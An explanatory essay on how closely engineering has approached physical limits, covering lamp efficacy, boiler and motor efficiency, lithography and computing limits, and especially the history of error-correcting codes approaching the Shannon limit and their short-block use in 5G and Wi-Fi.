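# How closely engineering has approached physical limits in communications, engines and transport, and what this suggests for AI computing

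## Physical limits and how to measure the distance to them

The laws of physics limit what many machines can do. No engine turns all of its heat into work, and no radio link carries error-free data faster than its bandwidth, signal power and noise permit. Engineers have come very close to some of these limits and stopped far short of others.

Communications is the clearest case of engineering coming close to a physical limit. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) describes error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. According to the history in *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), one of these codes came within 0.04 decibels of the Shannon limit in simulation, meaning it needed less than 1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Airliners, by contrast, fly slower than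 physics allows, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003. In 2009 airliners cruised at about 480 to 510 knots, according to *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (MIT School of Engineering), while the Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525.

### Three kinds of ceiling

The word "limit" can mean three things. A physical bound is the best value of a quantity that the laws of physics allow, given stated assumptions. A paradigm limit is the best value that engineers can reach with the present kind of device, such as the silicon transistor. The economic optimum is the performance beyond which a further gain costs more than it is worth to the buyer. For an incandescent light bulb, these three levels of performance are very different.

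Engineers rate lamps in lumens per watt, which is the visible light a lamp produces for each watt of electricity, weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. The eye responds most strongly to green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres, and a lamp that turned all its electricity into that one colour would give 683 lumens per watt. People usually want white light, which has a lower limit. *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (Murphy, 2013) puts the physical limit for light that people see as white at 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on the colour quality and warmth of the light.

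A tungsten filament cannot come near this limit because it makes light by being hot, and hot bodies radiate over a broad range of wavelengths. Murphy calculates that only 6% of the radiation from an ideal glowing body at 2,800 kelvin is visible. A hotter body gives more light per watt, up to a peak of 96 lumens per watt at 6,640 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. Tungsten melts at about 3,700 kelvin, where it gives roughly 52 lumens per watt, and this is the paradigm limit of the tungsten bulb.

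Household bulbs reached only about 15 lumens per watt, well short even of that. A hotter filament is more efficient but burns out sooner, and RP Photonics' *Incandescent lamps* gives the usual compromise as a life of about 1,000 hours. Studio flood lamps, whose buyers accept frequent replacement, reach about 33 lumens per watt. The household figure was therefore an economic optimum, and a large enough change in the price of bulbs or electricity would have moved it.

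Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) got past the paradigm limit because they don't make light by heating a material. In *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, Paoli and Cullen (2019) use a 2015 LED benchmark of 107 lumens per watt, already more than an ideal glowing body gives at any temperature. They estimate that LED lamps could eventually reach 284 to 350 lumens per watt. They call such a figure a technical efficiency limit, meaning the best steady performance after allowing for unavoidable losses and ignoring cost. This is close to a paradigm limit. For LEDs it nearly equals the physical bound, whereas for tungsten the two differ by a factor of five to seven.

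### Ratios, orders of magnitude and decibels

The gap between a bound and practice is a ratio. For the household bulb, it is between 17 and 25 against the white-light bound and about 3.5 against tungsten at its melting point. Other technologies have gaps barely above one or in the millions, so engineers often use logarithms. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude. The decibel (dB) divides each order of magnitude into ten steps, so a ratio *r* equals 10 log₁₀ *r* decibels. When ratios are multiplied, their decibels are added. A factor of two is about 3 dB and a factor of ten is 10 dB, so a factor of twenty is about 13 dB.

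| Gap as a ratio | Orders of magnitude | Decibels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.004 | 0.04 | The code of 2001 against the Shannon limit |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | A link that uses twice the necessary power |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 5.4 | A household bulb against tungsten at its melting point |
| 20 | 1.3 | 13 | A household bulb against 300 lumens per watt |
| 1,200,000 | 6.1 | 61 | An airliner against the speed of light |

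The same shortfall can look large or small depending on the quantity used to measure it. Shannon's formula limits a radio link to log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, which is 9.97 when the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise. If an imperfect code wastes half of the power, the link carries what a perfect code would carry at a ratio of 500, or 8.97 bits per second per hertz. The gap is a factor of two in power, but a perfect code would carry only about 11% more data at the same power.

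Efficiencies close to 100% can also mislead. Paoli and Cullen put the best industrial electric motors at 96.8% efficiency and the technical limit at about 98%. Closing that gap would yield only 1.2% more work from the same electricity, but it would cut the wasted share from 3.2% of the input to 2%, a drop of more than a third, so the motor would need less cooling.

A computer's measured distance from the physical limit depends heavily on what is counted. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy of a modern logic gate at 10³ to 10⁶ times the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. For AI hardware producing text, the same paper gives a gap of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. This larger figure includes all of the roughly 10¹² arithmetic operations that a language model performs for each token (a word or fragment of a word), so it partly reflects the algorithm as well as the efficiency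 of the transistors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that energy comparisons are meaningful only when researchers state where the system begins and ends and which energy uses they include.

### What a bound assumes

Every bound depends on certain conditions, and no device can do better than the bound while those conditions hold. Engineers can improve the device or change the conditions.

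The Shannon limit shows how much the second course can yield. Costello and Forney state it as a minimum for the energy per bit, divided by the noise power per hertz:

(2^η − 1) / η

Here η is the number of bits per second that the link carries per hertz of bandwidth. At η = 2 the minimum is 3/2, or 1.76 dB. If the transmitter spreads the same data over ever more bandwidth, η approaches zero and the minimum falls towards ln 2, about 0.69, or −1.59 dB. Unlimited bandwidth therefore lowers the minimum by 3.35 dB, more than a factor of two in power, which no code could do while η stayed at 2.

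Other limits also depend on conditions that can change. Europhysics News (2010) gives the maximum efficiency of a solar cell as 67% in ordinary sunlight and 87% under the greatest possible concentration. The Carnot limit on engines depends on two temperatures and rises if the hot side gets hotter. The Landauer limit applies to logic that discards information, so a computer built from reversible operations could in principle go below it. Each of these changes has a drawback. Radio bandwidth is scarce, and a solar plant that concentrates light needs mirrors or lenses that follow the Sun.

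Chipmakers got around a physical limit that looked firm. They print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and diffraction blurs the image. The physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the smallest spot a lens can form, which with modern optics is the wavelength divided by about 2.8, as Markov (2014) explains in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*. For the industry's 193-nanometre lasers that is 69 nanometres, so transistors with 65-nanometre features should have been out of reach. Yet manufacturers used the same lasers to make chips down to the 14-nanometre generation. They lit the mask asymmetrically and dropped the assumption that the mask must look like the picture it prints, using software to shift the mask's edges until the blurred image matched the intended design. Markov concludes that when a limit obstructs progress, understanding its assumptions is a key to getting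 round it.

### Which limits obstruct progress

Markov sorts the limits on computing into five classes, which he takes from work by Meindl in 1995 and by Davis and colleagues in 2001. Fundamental limits, such as the speed of light and the Landauer limit, apply to machines of any design. Material limits depend on the properties of a substance, such as how readily electrons move through silicon or how far apart its atoms sit. Device limits apply to individual components. The transistor has a severe one because its insulating layer had shrunk to a few atoms by the time Markov wrote. Circuit limits arise when components are joined together, because wires add delay and the chip has to shed its heat. System limits include the difficulty of synchronizing billions of parts, checking that a design works, and paying for it.

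Only the fundamental limits are strictly physical bounds. The other classes are mostly paradigm limits, though system-level costs overlap with the economic optimum. The incandescent bulb fits this scheme fairly well. Tungsten's melting point is a material limit, and filament wear is a device limit. LEDs avoid both but are subject to the same fundamental limit.

Markov also asks whether a limit is "tight", meaning it obstructs the long-term improvement of something people care about. Many fundamental limits are not tight. Lloyd calculated from basic constants of physics that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 years, and Krauss calculated 600. The industry's 2013 roadmap projected 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. Both kinds of estimate can be correct, but only the roadmap's was useful for planning chip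 designs.

One fundamental limit that Markov does find reasonably tight comes from a short 1988 paper by Fisher on how far parallel processors can speed up a calculation. The limit follows only from the finite speed of signals. A result computed in *t* steps can depend only on processors close enough for their signals to arrive in that time. A flat chip has about *t*² such processors, each performing at most *t* operations, so the result can depend on about *t*³ operations in all. A calculation that takes 10¹² steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10⁴ steps on a flat chip, or 10³ in three dimensions, however many processors the designer adds. Constant factors would shift these numbers.

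### Bounds on efficiency and bounds on speed

IEEE's *Efficient Energy Conversion* defines efficiency as useful output divided by total input. Conservation of energy keeps this ratio at or below 100%, so a machine at 40% can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. The possible gain is usually smaller because a stricter bound, such as Carnot's, applies.

Some published efficiency figures exceed 100% because they leave out part of the energy input. Paoli and Cullen give a technical limit of 101% for gas boilers. Energy statistics don't count the heat held in the water vapour from burning fuel, but a condensing boiler recovers some of it. Their figures for air conditioners are 550 to 850% because an air conditioner moves heat, and the calculation counts only the electricity that drives the pump.

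A domestic boiler is close to one physical limit and far from another. It is close to 100% efficient under the first law of thermodynamics, which only tracks where the energy goes, so by that measure it has almost nothing left to gain. Paoli and Cullen put its efficiency at around 15% under the second law, which also accounts for how much work the energy could have done. That leaves room for improvement by a factor of nearly seven. The second-law figure is low because burning gas at a high temperature to make lukewarm water wastes most of the fuel's capacity for work, some of which could have driven a heat pump. Paoli and Cullen use the first-law figure because householders want low-temperature heat rather than work. This is a reasonable way to judge how much better a boiler could be, but a poor guide to how best to heat a house.

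Speed has no useful equivalent of 100% efficiency. The ultimate limit is the speed of light, which is about 1.2 million times faster than an airliner at 900 km/h. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates a gap of similar size, about 6.5 orders of magnitude, between present chips and the Landauer limit for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The two ratios should not be read the same way, because chip designers try to reduce the energy used per operation, and the Landauer limit is a floor on that energy, though a remote one. The speed of light is no guide for aircraft designers, because other obstacles arise at far lower speeds. Near the speed of sound, flying faster takes more fuel than airlines are willing to pay for. Even without air resistance, a vehicle circling close to the Earth's surface at more than about 28,000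 km/h, some 38,000 times slower than light, would climb away from it unless something held it down.

Chip designers already work close to the limit set by the speed of light. A processor running at 5 gigahertz completes a clock cycle in 200 picoseconds, during which light travels 6 centimetres. Markov notes that this is close to the size of the chip, and signals in real wires are slower, so a signal cannot cross the chip in one cycle.

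## Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

Every communication link has to cope with noise, the random disturbance that mixes with a signal on its way to the receiver. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), showed that noise limits how fast a link can carry data but not how accurately. Each link, or channel, has a capacity. Below that rate the sender can make errors as rare as anyone likes, and above it some errors are unavoidable. For a radio link the capacity is

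C = W log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is average signal power divided by average noise power. With a bandwidth of one megahertz and equal signal and noise power, the capacity is one million bits per second. If the signal has only a tenth of the noise power, the capacity is still about 138,000 bits per second.

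The formula assumes that the noise adds to the signal, is equally strong at every frequency in the band, and follows the Gaussian bell curve. Massey (1992), in *Deep-Space Communications and Coding*, wrote that no one had ever observed a deviation from this description in radio from distant spacecraft.

An error-correcting code has to spread each bit of data over many transmitted bits to get near capacity. A code's rate is the number of data bits divided by the number of transmitted bits, so a code of rate 1/2 sends two bits for each bit of data.

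### Why good codes exist

Shannon's proof shows that a code chosen at random is almost certain to be good, but it doesn't construct one. The argument is shortest for an erasure channel, where each bit either arrives correctly or goes missing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Capacity-approaching codes* works through that case. Suppose the channel loses half of the bits at random, and the sender wants to convey 400 bits of data in a block of 1,000.

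1. The sender and receiver agree on a codebook made by tossing coins. It has 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, one for each possible message, and each entry is a random string of 1,000 bits, called a codeword.
2. The sender transmits the codeword for the message. About 500 of its bits arrive, and the receiver can see which places are blank.
3. The receiver looks for codewords that agree with all 500 surviving bits. The right codeword always does. Any particular wrong one does so with a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, because each of its bits came from a separate coin toss.
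4. There are about 2⁴⁰⁰ wrong codewords, so the chance that even one of them fits is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰.

For a code of rate R and block length n on a channel that loses a fraction p of the bits, the chance of confusing the transmitted codeword with another is about 2^(nR) × 2^(−n(1−p)). This chance shrinks exponentially with n as long as R is less than 1 − p, which is the capacity of the erasure channel. A code with a rate above capacity must fail, because the roughly n(1 − p) surviving bits can distinguish at most about 2^(n(1−p)) codewords, fewer than the 2^(nR) in the code.

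The calculation gives an average over all random codebooks, so at least one codebook must do as well as the average, and most come close to it. Science News reports that coding theorists used to joke that almost all codes are good except the ones they know about. A random codebook is hard to use because it has no structure, so the receiver has to compare what arrived with about 10¹²⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Longer blocks make the list longer, but Peter Elias of MIT showed in 1955 that a code needs long blocks to get close to capacity with few errors.

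Elias also proved that linear codes, in which each check depends only on whether certain bits include an even or odd number of 1s, are on average as good as random ones. Linear codes are easy to encode, but finding one that was also easy to decode near capacity took about forty more years.

### The starting gap

Costello and Forney measure progress from the simplest link, which sends each bit as a positive or negative pulse without coding. This link needs an energy per bit 9.6 dB above the noise power per hertz to get at most 1 bit in 100,000 wrong. The Shannon limit at the same spectral efficiency (bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth) is 1.76 dB, so the gap is 7.8 dB, or a factor of six in power. With unlimited bandwidth, the limit falls to −1.59 dB and the gap grows to 11.2 dB, or a factor of 13.

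The coding gain is the number of decibels by which a code lowers the energy needed per bit, compared with no code at the same error rate. The gap to the Shannon limit shrinks by less than this, because the code uses extra bandwidth, which lowers the limit too. A code of rate 1/2, for example, needs twice the bandwidth to carry the same data. The table therefore compares each code with the limit at that code's spectral efficiency. The coding gains come from Costello and Forney, and the limits and gaps for the older codes follow from the formula. The error rate is 1 in 100,000, except in the last row, where it is 1 in a million.

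| Code | Energy per bit needed (dB) | Shannon limit (dB) | Gap (dB) | Gap as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 9.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Hamming code, 26 data bits in 31 (1950) | 8.7 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Golay code, 12 data bits in 23 (1949) | 7.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Mariner block code, 6 data bits in 32 (1969) | 5.8 | −1.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Convolutional code with 64 states (about 1970) | about 3.6 | 0 | about 3.6 | 2.3 |
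| NASA concatenated code (1977) | 2.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Turbo code (1993) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| Low-density parity-check code (2001) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

### From Hamming codes to Voyager

Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon at Bell Laboratories, devised a family of codes that can repair one wrong bit in each block. A small member of the family protects four data bits with three check bits. The sender sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

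- check A: bits 1, 2, 3 and 5
- check B: bits 1, 2, 4 and 6
- check C: bits 2, 3, 4 and 7

The message 1011 becomes 1011000. If noise flips bit 3, checks A and C come out odd while B stays even. Bit 3 is the only bit in A and C but not B, so the receiver can identify the error and flip the bit back. A more powerful code, published by the Swiss mathematician Marcel Golay, can repair any three errors in 23 bits.

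Neither code closed much of the gap. Check bits take a share of the transmitter's energy, which leaves less for each transmitted bit, so noise causes more errors. The code has to correct these extra errors before it gains anything. Costello and Forney add that the codes are very short by modern standards and that their receivers discarded information. A receiver measures a voltage for each pulse. A reading far above zero is almost certainly a 1, while one just above zero could easily be a 0 that noise has pushed upwards. The early decoders recorded both as a 1, a practice called hard decision.

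On the deep-space channel, hard decisions reduce the capacity by a factor of 2/π, a loss of 2.0 dB. Massey points out that this would have cancelled nearly all of the 2.2 dB that NASA expected to gain from the code on its 1969 Mariner spacecraft. With soft decisions, the receiver records each voltage on an eight-level scale, which cuts the loss to about 0.1 dB.

Most coding research in the 1960s nevertheless stayed with hard decisions. Researchers tried to make codewords differ in as many places as possible, using algebra that also gave fast decoders. This work produced the Reed-Solomon codes, later used on compact discs, but it didn't lead to codes near the Shannon limit. Codes near the limit resemble random ones, and in a random code the typical distance between codewords matters more than the smallest distance.

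Elias had already started another line of work with convolutional codes. Their encoder remembers the last few data bits and computes each transmitted bit from these and the newest one. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi described an efficient way to decode them. The memory can be in only a limited number of states, and for each state the decoder keeps the most likely history that leads to it and discards the others. The work per bit stays the same however long the message is, and using soft decisions adds very little work. A code with 64 states gains about 6 dB.

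In 1966 David Forney proposed using two codes in succession, which he called concatenation. NASA adopted the idea for the Voyager probes, launched in 1977. An inner convolutional code removes most of the errors, and those that remain come in bursts. The outer Reed-Solomon code treats each group of eight bits as a unit, so a burst that corrupts several neighbouring bits may count as only one or two errors. It can correct up to 16 wrong groups in a block of 255. The combination came within 2.5 dB of the Shannon limit.

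### Decoders that exchange estimates

In 1993 two French engineers from outside the field, Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, announced with a colleague a code that came within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit. Many experts assumed their simulations contained a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

Their turbo code sends the data along with two sets of check bits, one computed from the data in its original order and the other from the same data shuffled. The receiver has a decoder for each set. Each decoder estimates how likely each data bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the other, which uses them as a starting point. Berrou compares the decoders to two people solving a crossword, one with the across clues and the other with the down clues. The decoders usually agree after 4 to 10 exchanges, according to Science News.

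Robert Gallager had used the same principle more than thirty years earlier in his doctoral work at MIT. His low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes use many even-or-odd checks like Hamming's, but each check covers only a few of the thousands of bits in the block. The computers of the 1960s were not powerful enough to decode them, and researchers largely forgot them until the success of turbo codes led several groups to the same idea in the mid-1990s.

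Hamming's seven-bit code is too small to be a real LDPC code, but it can show how an LDPC decoder works. Suppose the sender transmits 1011000 over an erasure channel and bits 1, 4 and 5 go missing, so the receiver gets ? 0 1 ? ? 0 0. In MIT OpenCourseWare's account, the decoder can fill in a missing bit when it is the only one missing from a parity check.

1. Checks A and B each lack two bits and can't help yet. Check C lacks only bit 4. Its other bits are 0, 1 and 0, so bit 4 must be 1 to make the number of ones even.
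2. Check B now lacks only bit 1. Its other bits are 0, 1 and 0, so bit 1 is 1.
3. Check A now lacks only bit 5. Its other bits are 1, 0 and 1, so bit 5 is 0, and the block is complete.

Each step uses a single check, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the block. But the method sometimes fails even when the received bits contain enough information to recover the missing ones. If bits 1, 2 and 3 are missing, every check lacks at least two bits and the decoder gets stuck. Combining checks A and B would cancel out bits 1 and 2, leaving bit 3 as the only unknown. In Science News, the coding theorist Robert McEliece credits the inventors of turbo codes with settling for a good-enough decision instead of the best possible one.

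On a channel with Gaussian noise, the decoder never knows a bit for certain, so it works with probabilities. Suppose a check requires three bits to contain an even number of 1s, and the first two bits have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 of being 1. The third must be 1 if exactly one of the first two is, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Suppose also that the voltage received for the third bit gives a probability of 0.6 that it is a 1. The decoder combines the two probabilities by multiplying their odds, 0.35 and 1.5, which gives odds of 0.53, or a probability of about 0.35. Its best guess for the third bit therefore changes from 1 to 0. The decoder repeats such calculations for every bit and every check until the probabilities settle near 0 or 1.

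If an estimate returns to its source as if it were new evidence, the decoder counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. To prevent this, Berrou and his colleagues removed from each decoder's output whatever it had received from the other. LDPC decoders follow a similar rule. Their checks are also sparse, each covering only a few bits, so in a long block with randomly chosen connections, evidence has to pass through many steps before it can return to its source.

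### Predicting how close a code can come

A way to predict the performance of LDPC codes without building them made it possible to bring the codes within a few thousandths of a decibel of the Shannon limit. *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) gave a general method, now called density evolution, that follows the decoder's average progress from round to round in a very long code.

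On the erasure channel the method needs only one number per round. MIT OpenCourseWare uses a code of rate 1/2 in which every bit belongs to three checks and every check covers six bits. Suppose the channel loses 40% of the bits. A check can fill in a missing bit only if it knows the other five, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the check fails 92% of the time. For each check that a bit belongs to, the bit can also draw on its two other checks. It remains unknown if the channel lost it and both of those checks fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.922², or 34%. If x is the unknown share and p the share lost by the channel, the next value of x is

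p (1 − (1 − x)⁵)²

Repeating the calculation gives 34%, 31%, 28%, 26% and so on. Progress slows to less than two percentage points per round when about a fifth of the bits are unknown, then speeds up, and after 15 rounds fewer than 1% remain unknown. If the channel loses 45% of the bits, the decoder gets stuck with about 35% unknown. Decoding succeeds only if the loss is below a threshold of 42.9%, which is well short of Shannon's limit of 50% for a code of rate 1/2.

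Michael Luby and other computer scientists found that codes do better when some bits belong to many more checks than others. The decoder settles the heavily checked bits early, and these then help to settle the rest. With the numbers of checks chosen well, a code of rate 1/2 can tolerate the loss of 49.55% of its bits. Codes closer to capacity take more rounds to decode, because the designer has to shape them so that the decoder makes only slight progress in each round until near the end.

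With Gaussian noise, the calculation must track a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. A computer can do this numerically, then adjust the numbers of checks and repeat until the threshold stops improving. Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke (2001) used this method in *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* to find a code with a threshold 0.06 dB from the Shannon limit. In simulation, a code with blocks of a million bits came within 0.13 dB of the limit.

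Chung and colleagues refined the search and reported results in the same year for two codes of rate 1/2. The best code they found has a threshold within 0.0045 dB of the Shannon limit, which corresponds to 0.1% more power than the minimum. They calculated that figure for infinitely long blocks and unlimited decoding rounds. They also simulated a somewhat simpler code with blocks of 10 million bits, which came within 0.04 dB of the limit, or 0.9% more power, at an error rate of 1 bit in a million. In the first code, a few bits belong to as many as 8,000 checks each, while in the simulated code no bit belongs to more than 200.

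Both figures are measured against the limit for a sender restricted to two signal levels. At rate 1/2, this restriction raises the minimum power by almost 0.2 dB compared with Shannon's formula, which allows any signal levels. The simulated code is therefore a little over 0.2 dB from the formula's limit and uses about 5% more power than that minimum, as the table shows. The restriction matters less in links that use more bandwidth per bit, and hardly at all when bandwidth is plentiful. Blocks of 10 million bits are impractical for most purposes because filling one takes ten seconds at a million bits per second, so working links use shorter blocks and operate further from the limit.

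### Polar codes

The evidence that LDPC codes approach capacity under Gaussian noise was numerical. When Costello and Forney wrote in 2006, researchers had proved that such codes could come arbitrarily close to capacity only on the erasure channel. Polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan published in 2009, provably do so on every channel that has two input levels, treats zeros and ones alike, and has noise that affects each bit independently.

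The erasure channel is again the simplest example. Suppose each transmission has an even chance of being lost, and the sender has two bits, a and b. The sender transmits whether their sum is even or odd, and then b by itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to recover a, so it loses a with probability 3/4. Once it has a, either transmission gives b, so it loses b with probability only 1/4. The average probability of loss is still 1/2, but b now has a better channel than before and a has a worse one.

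Repeating the step on pairs of equally reliable positions gives loss probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. After many repetitions, nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless, and the share that is almost perfect approaches the channel's capacity. The sender puts data in the almost perfect positions and fills the rest with fixed bits that the receiver already knows. The decoder's work grows only slightly faster than the block length.

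The proof concerns very long blocks. At practical lengths, polar codes with Arıkan's original decoder do worse than good LDPC codes, and they became competitive only after other researchers improved the decoder. Fifth-generation mobile networks use polar codes for short control messages and LDPC codes for data.

### Why the gap closed

Power is valuable on a spacecraft. According to Massey, NASA's engineers in the mid-1960s valued each decibel on the link from a distant probe to Earth at about $1 million. The alternatives to a better code were a stronger transmitter or a larger antenna, both of which add weight. The decoder is the only complicated part of the system, and it stays on the ground, where its size and cost matter much less. Deep-space links also have plenty of bandwidth, so designers could add check bits freely. Even small improvements remained valuable as codes approached the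 Shannon limit. Around 2005, Science News put the possible savings from the newest codes at tens of millions of dollars per mission.

Telephone modems provided a second market, because an extra decibel meant faster data over the same line. The V.34 modem standard of 1994 used a 16-state relative of the convolutional code and offered larger versions as options. Moving from 16 to 64 states gained only 0.45 dB and multiplied the decoding work by 16. If larger versions of the older codes had remained the only way forward, coding might have stopped at a paradigm limit well short of Shannon's. The turbo code avoided this by gaining 1.6 dB over NASA's concatenated code with about the same decoding work.

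Engineers can make a change like that without waiting for a new material, because a code is only a procedure. When the main antenna of NASA's Galileo probe to Jupiter failed to open and could not be repaired, engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft's computers with a stronger code. It used an inner convolutional code with 16,384 states and brought the total coding gain to about 10.2 dB. JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, had already found a code of this type that needed 2.1 dB less than Voyager's and came within 2 dB of the Shannon limit, according to *Modulation and coding technology for deep space and satellite applications*.

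Researchers also knew from Shannon's proof how much improvement remained and that suitable codes were plentiful. Their own sense of progress was less reliable. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, a coding theorist gave a talk remembered for the claim that coding was dead, although the best practical codes then still used roughly twice the necessary power. Costello and Forney think the speaker was right about algebraic codes, which had reached the point of diminishing returns, but wrong about the field as a whole.

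At the same workshop Irwin Jacobs, who was building decoders commercially, stood up holding an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Around 1970 a prototype Viterbi decoder for 64 states filled a rack, and by about 1975 Jacobs's company had put one on a chip. Electronics became about a million times faster between the workshop and 2006. Gallager told Science News that the largest computer at MIT in the early 1960s was about as powerful as a mobile phone of 2005. By the time NASA adopted turbo codes, it could decode them without custom hardware. NASA Tech Briefs' *Software for Turbo Decoding on Digital Signal Processors* (2002) describes a software decoder for eight commercial chips.

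Codes with blocks of millions of bits needed cheap electronics, but that doesn't fully explain when they arrived. Costello and Forney understand why engineers ignored LDPC codes in the 1960s and 1970s, but find it harder to explain why this continued until the mid-1990s. Forney's employer, Codex, held the patents and never seriously considered using them. The code that finally came within 0.04 dB of the Shannon limit in simulation needed one addition to Gallager's design, letting some bits take part in more checks than others.

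## Working communication links: radio and optical fibre

Working links use blocks of hundreds or thousands of bits, because the record code's 10-million-bit blocks would cause too much delay for a phone call or a factory robot. Even the best possible code falls short of capacity when blocks are that short.

### What short blocks cost

A channel that flips each bit with a probability of 11% has a capacity of 0.5 data bits per transmitted bit. In a block of 1,000 bits, noise flips 110 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the sender will accept one failed block in 1,000, the code has to cope with about 141 flips. A channel that flipped 14.1% of bits would have a capacity of 0.41, which is roughly the best rate for blocks of 1,000 bits. In a block of a million bits, the standard deviation is only about 313 flips around an average of 110,000. The code then has to cope with flips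 in 11.1% of bits, and the best rate rises to 0.497.

Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, gave a general formula for this loss:

R ≈ C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε)

Here R is the best rate, C the capacity, n the block length and ε the share of blocks that may fail. V is the channel dispersion, which measures how unevenly the noise falls. For a channel that flips a fraction p of the bits, V is p(1 − p) × (log₂((1 − p)/p))², or 0.89 when p is 0.11. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε, which is 3.09 for 1 in 1,000. At n = 1,000, the loss is √(0.89/1,000) × 3.09, or 0.09.

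| Block length | Time to send at a million bits per second | Best rate, 1 block in 1,000 fails | Best rate, 1 block in a million fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 10 milliseconds | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.491 | 0.486 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 second | 0.497 | 0.496 |

Halving the loss in data rate takes a block four times as long, so keeping the delay short lowers the data rate, and high reliability lowers it further. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory*, describe a 5G service for uses such as industrial automation that needs delays of milliseconds and 99.999% reliability. For 6G they expect delays of microseconds and 99.9999% reliability.

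Fast links can use long codes with little delay, because a long block takes little time to send. Arıkan, ul Hassan and colleagues (2015), in *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding*, recommend strong, long codes for short-range links running at several gigabits per second. Where the delay had to be very short, they found that convolutional codes with Viterbi decoding, a technique from the 1960s, were still the best choice.

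A link that can repeat failed blocks doesn't need such a reliable code. For messages of 1,000 data bits on the 11% channel, Polyanskiy and colleagues calculated that average throughput is highest when about one block in 60 fails. Their approximation gives 0.45 data bits per transmitted bit at that failure rate, counting the repeats. A code that fails only once in a million blocks would deliver 0.41. However, the repeated blocks arrive late.

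### Gaps in 5G and Wi-Fi

*Efficient Error-Correcting Codes in the Short Blocklength Regime* (Coşkun, Durisi and colleagues, 2018) measures how much extra power short blocks need. It considers codes of rate 1/2 with two signal levels and Gaussian noise, and allows one block in a million to fail. With 1,024 symbols, the best possible code needs about 1.4 dB more than the Shannon limit, or 38% more power. With 128 symbols, it needs 3.3 to 3.5 dB more, which is over twice the power. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a 128-symbol convolutional code came within 0.07 dB of the estimated best for that length. It is still well short of the Shannon limit, but only a longer block could bring it much closer.

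Wi-Fi, like 5G, uses LDPC codes for data. The longest block in the 2009 Wi-Fi standard is 1,944 bits. A 5G block can carry up to 8,448 data bits, which become about 17,000 transmitted bits at rate 1/2. If the 1.4 dB loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the block length, as the formula suggests, the unavoidable loss at the same failure rate is about 1 dB for Wi-Fi and 0.3 dB for 5G.

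Real codes lose somewhat more. *A Golden Decade of Polar Codes* (2023) reports that in simulations of short codes at a rate of 8/9, 5G's polar codes needed up to 0.8 dB less power than LDPC codes and up to 1.2 dB less than turbo codes. So in the worst case, the LDPC code needed at least 0.8 dB more power than the best possible code of its length. Polyanskiy and colleagues estimated in 2010 that block length accounted for about half of the gap between the best existing codes and capacity, and that better codes could close the other half.

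Radio conditions also change as people move, and a code designed for one noise level wastes capacity at another. *Beyond 1→N Decoding* (2026) describes how a 5G transmitter starts from a single code with many check bits and leaves out those it probably won't need. If decoding fails, it can send some of the missing bits instead of repeating the whole block. The code stays close to capacity over a wide range of rates. Wi-Fi offers only a fixed set of rates, so when conditions fall between two of them, the link has to use the slower one.

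### The power the decoder uses

The Shannon limit takes account of signal power but not the power the receiver uses for decoding. This makes little difference for a space probe, but on short links the decoder can use more power than the transmitter. *On the Total Power Capacity of Regular-LDPC Codes with Iterative Message-Passing Decoders* (Ganesan, Grover and colleagues, 2015) gives typical figures for links of several gigabits per second as hundreds of milliwatts for decoding and tens of milliwatts for transmission. If a link uses 200 milliwatts to decode and 20 to transmit, a code that needs 1 dB less signal power saves about 4 milliwatts. But if its decoder needs 10% more power, decoding takes an extra 20 milliwatts, and the link's total power rises by about 16 milliwatts.

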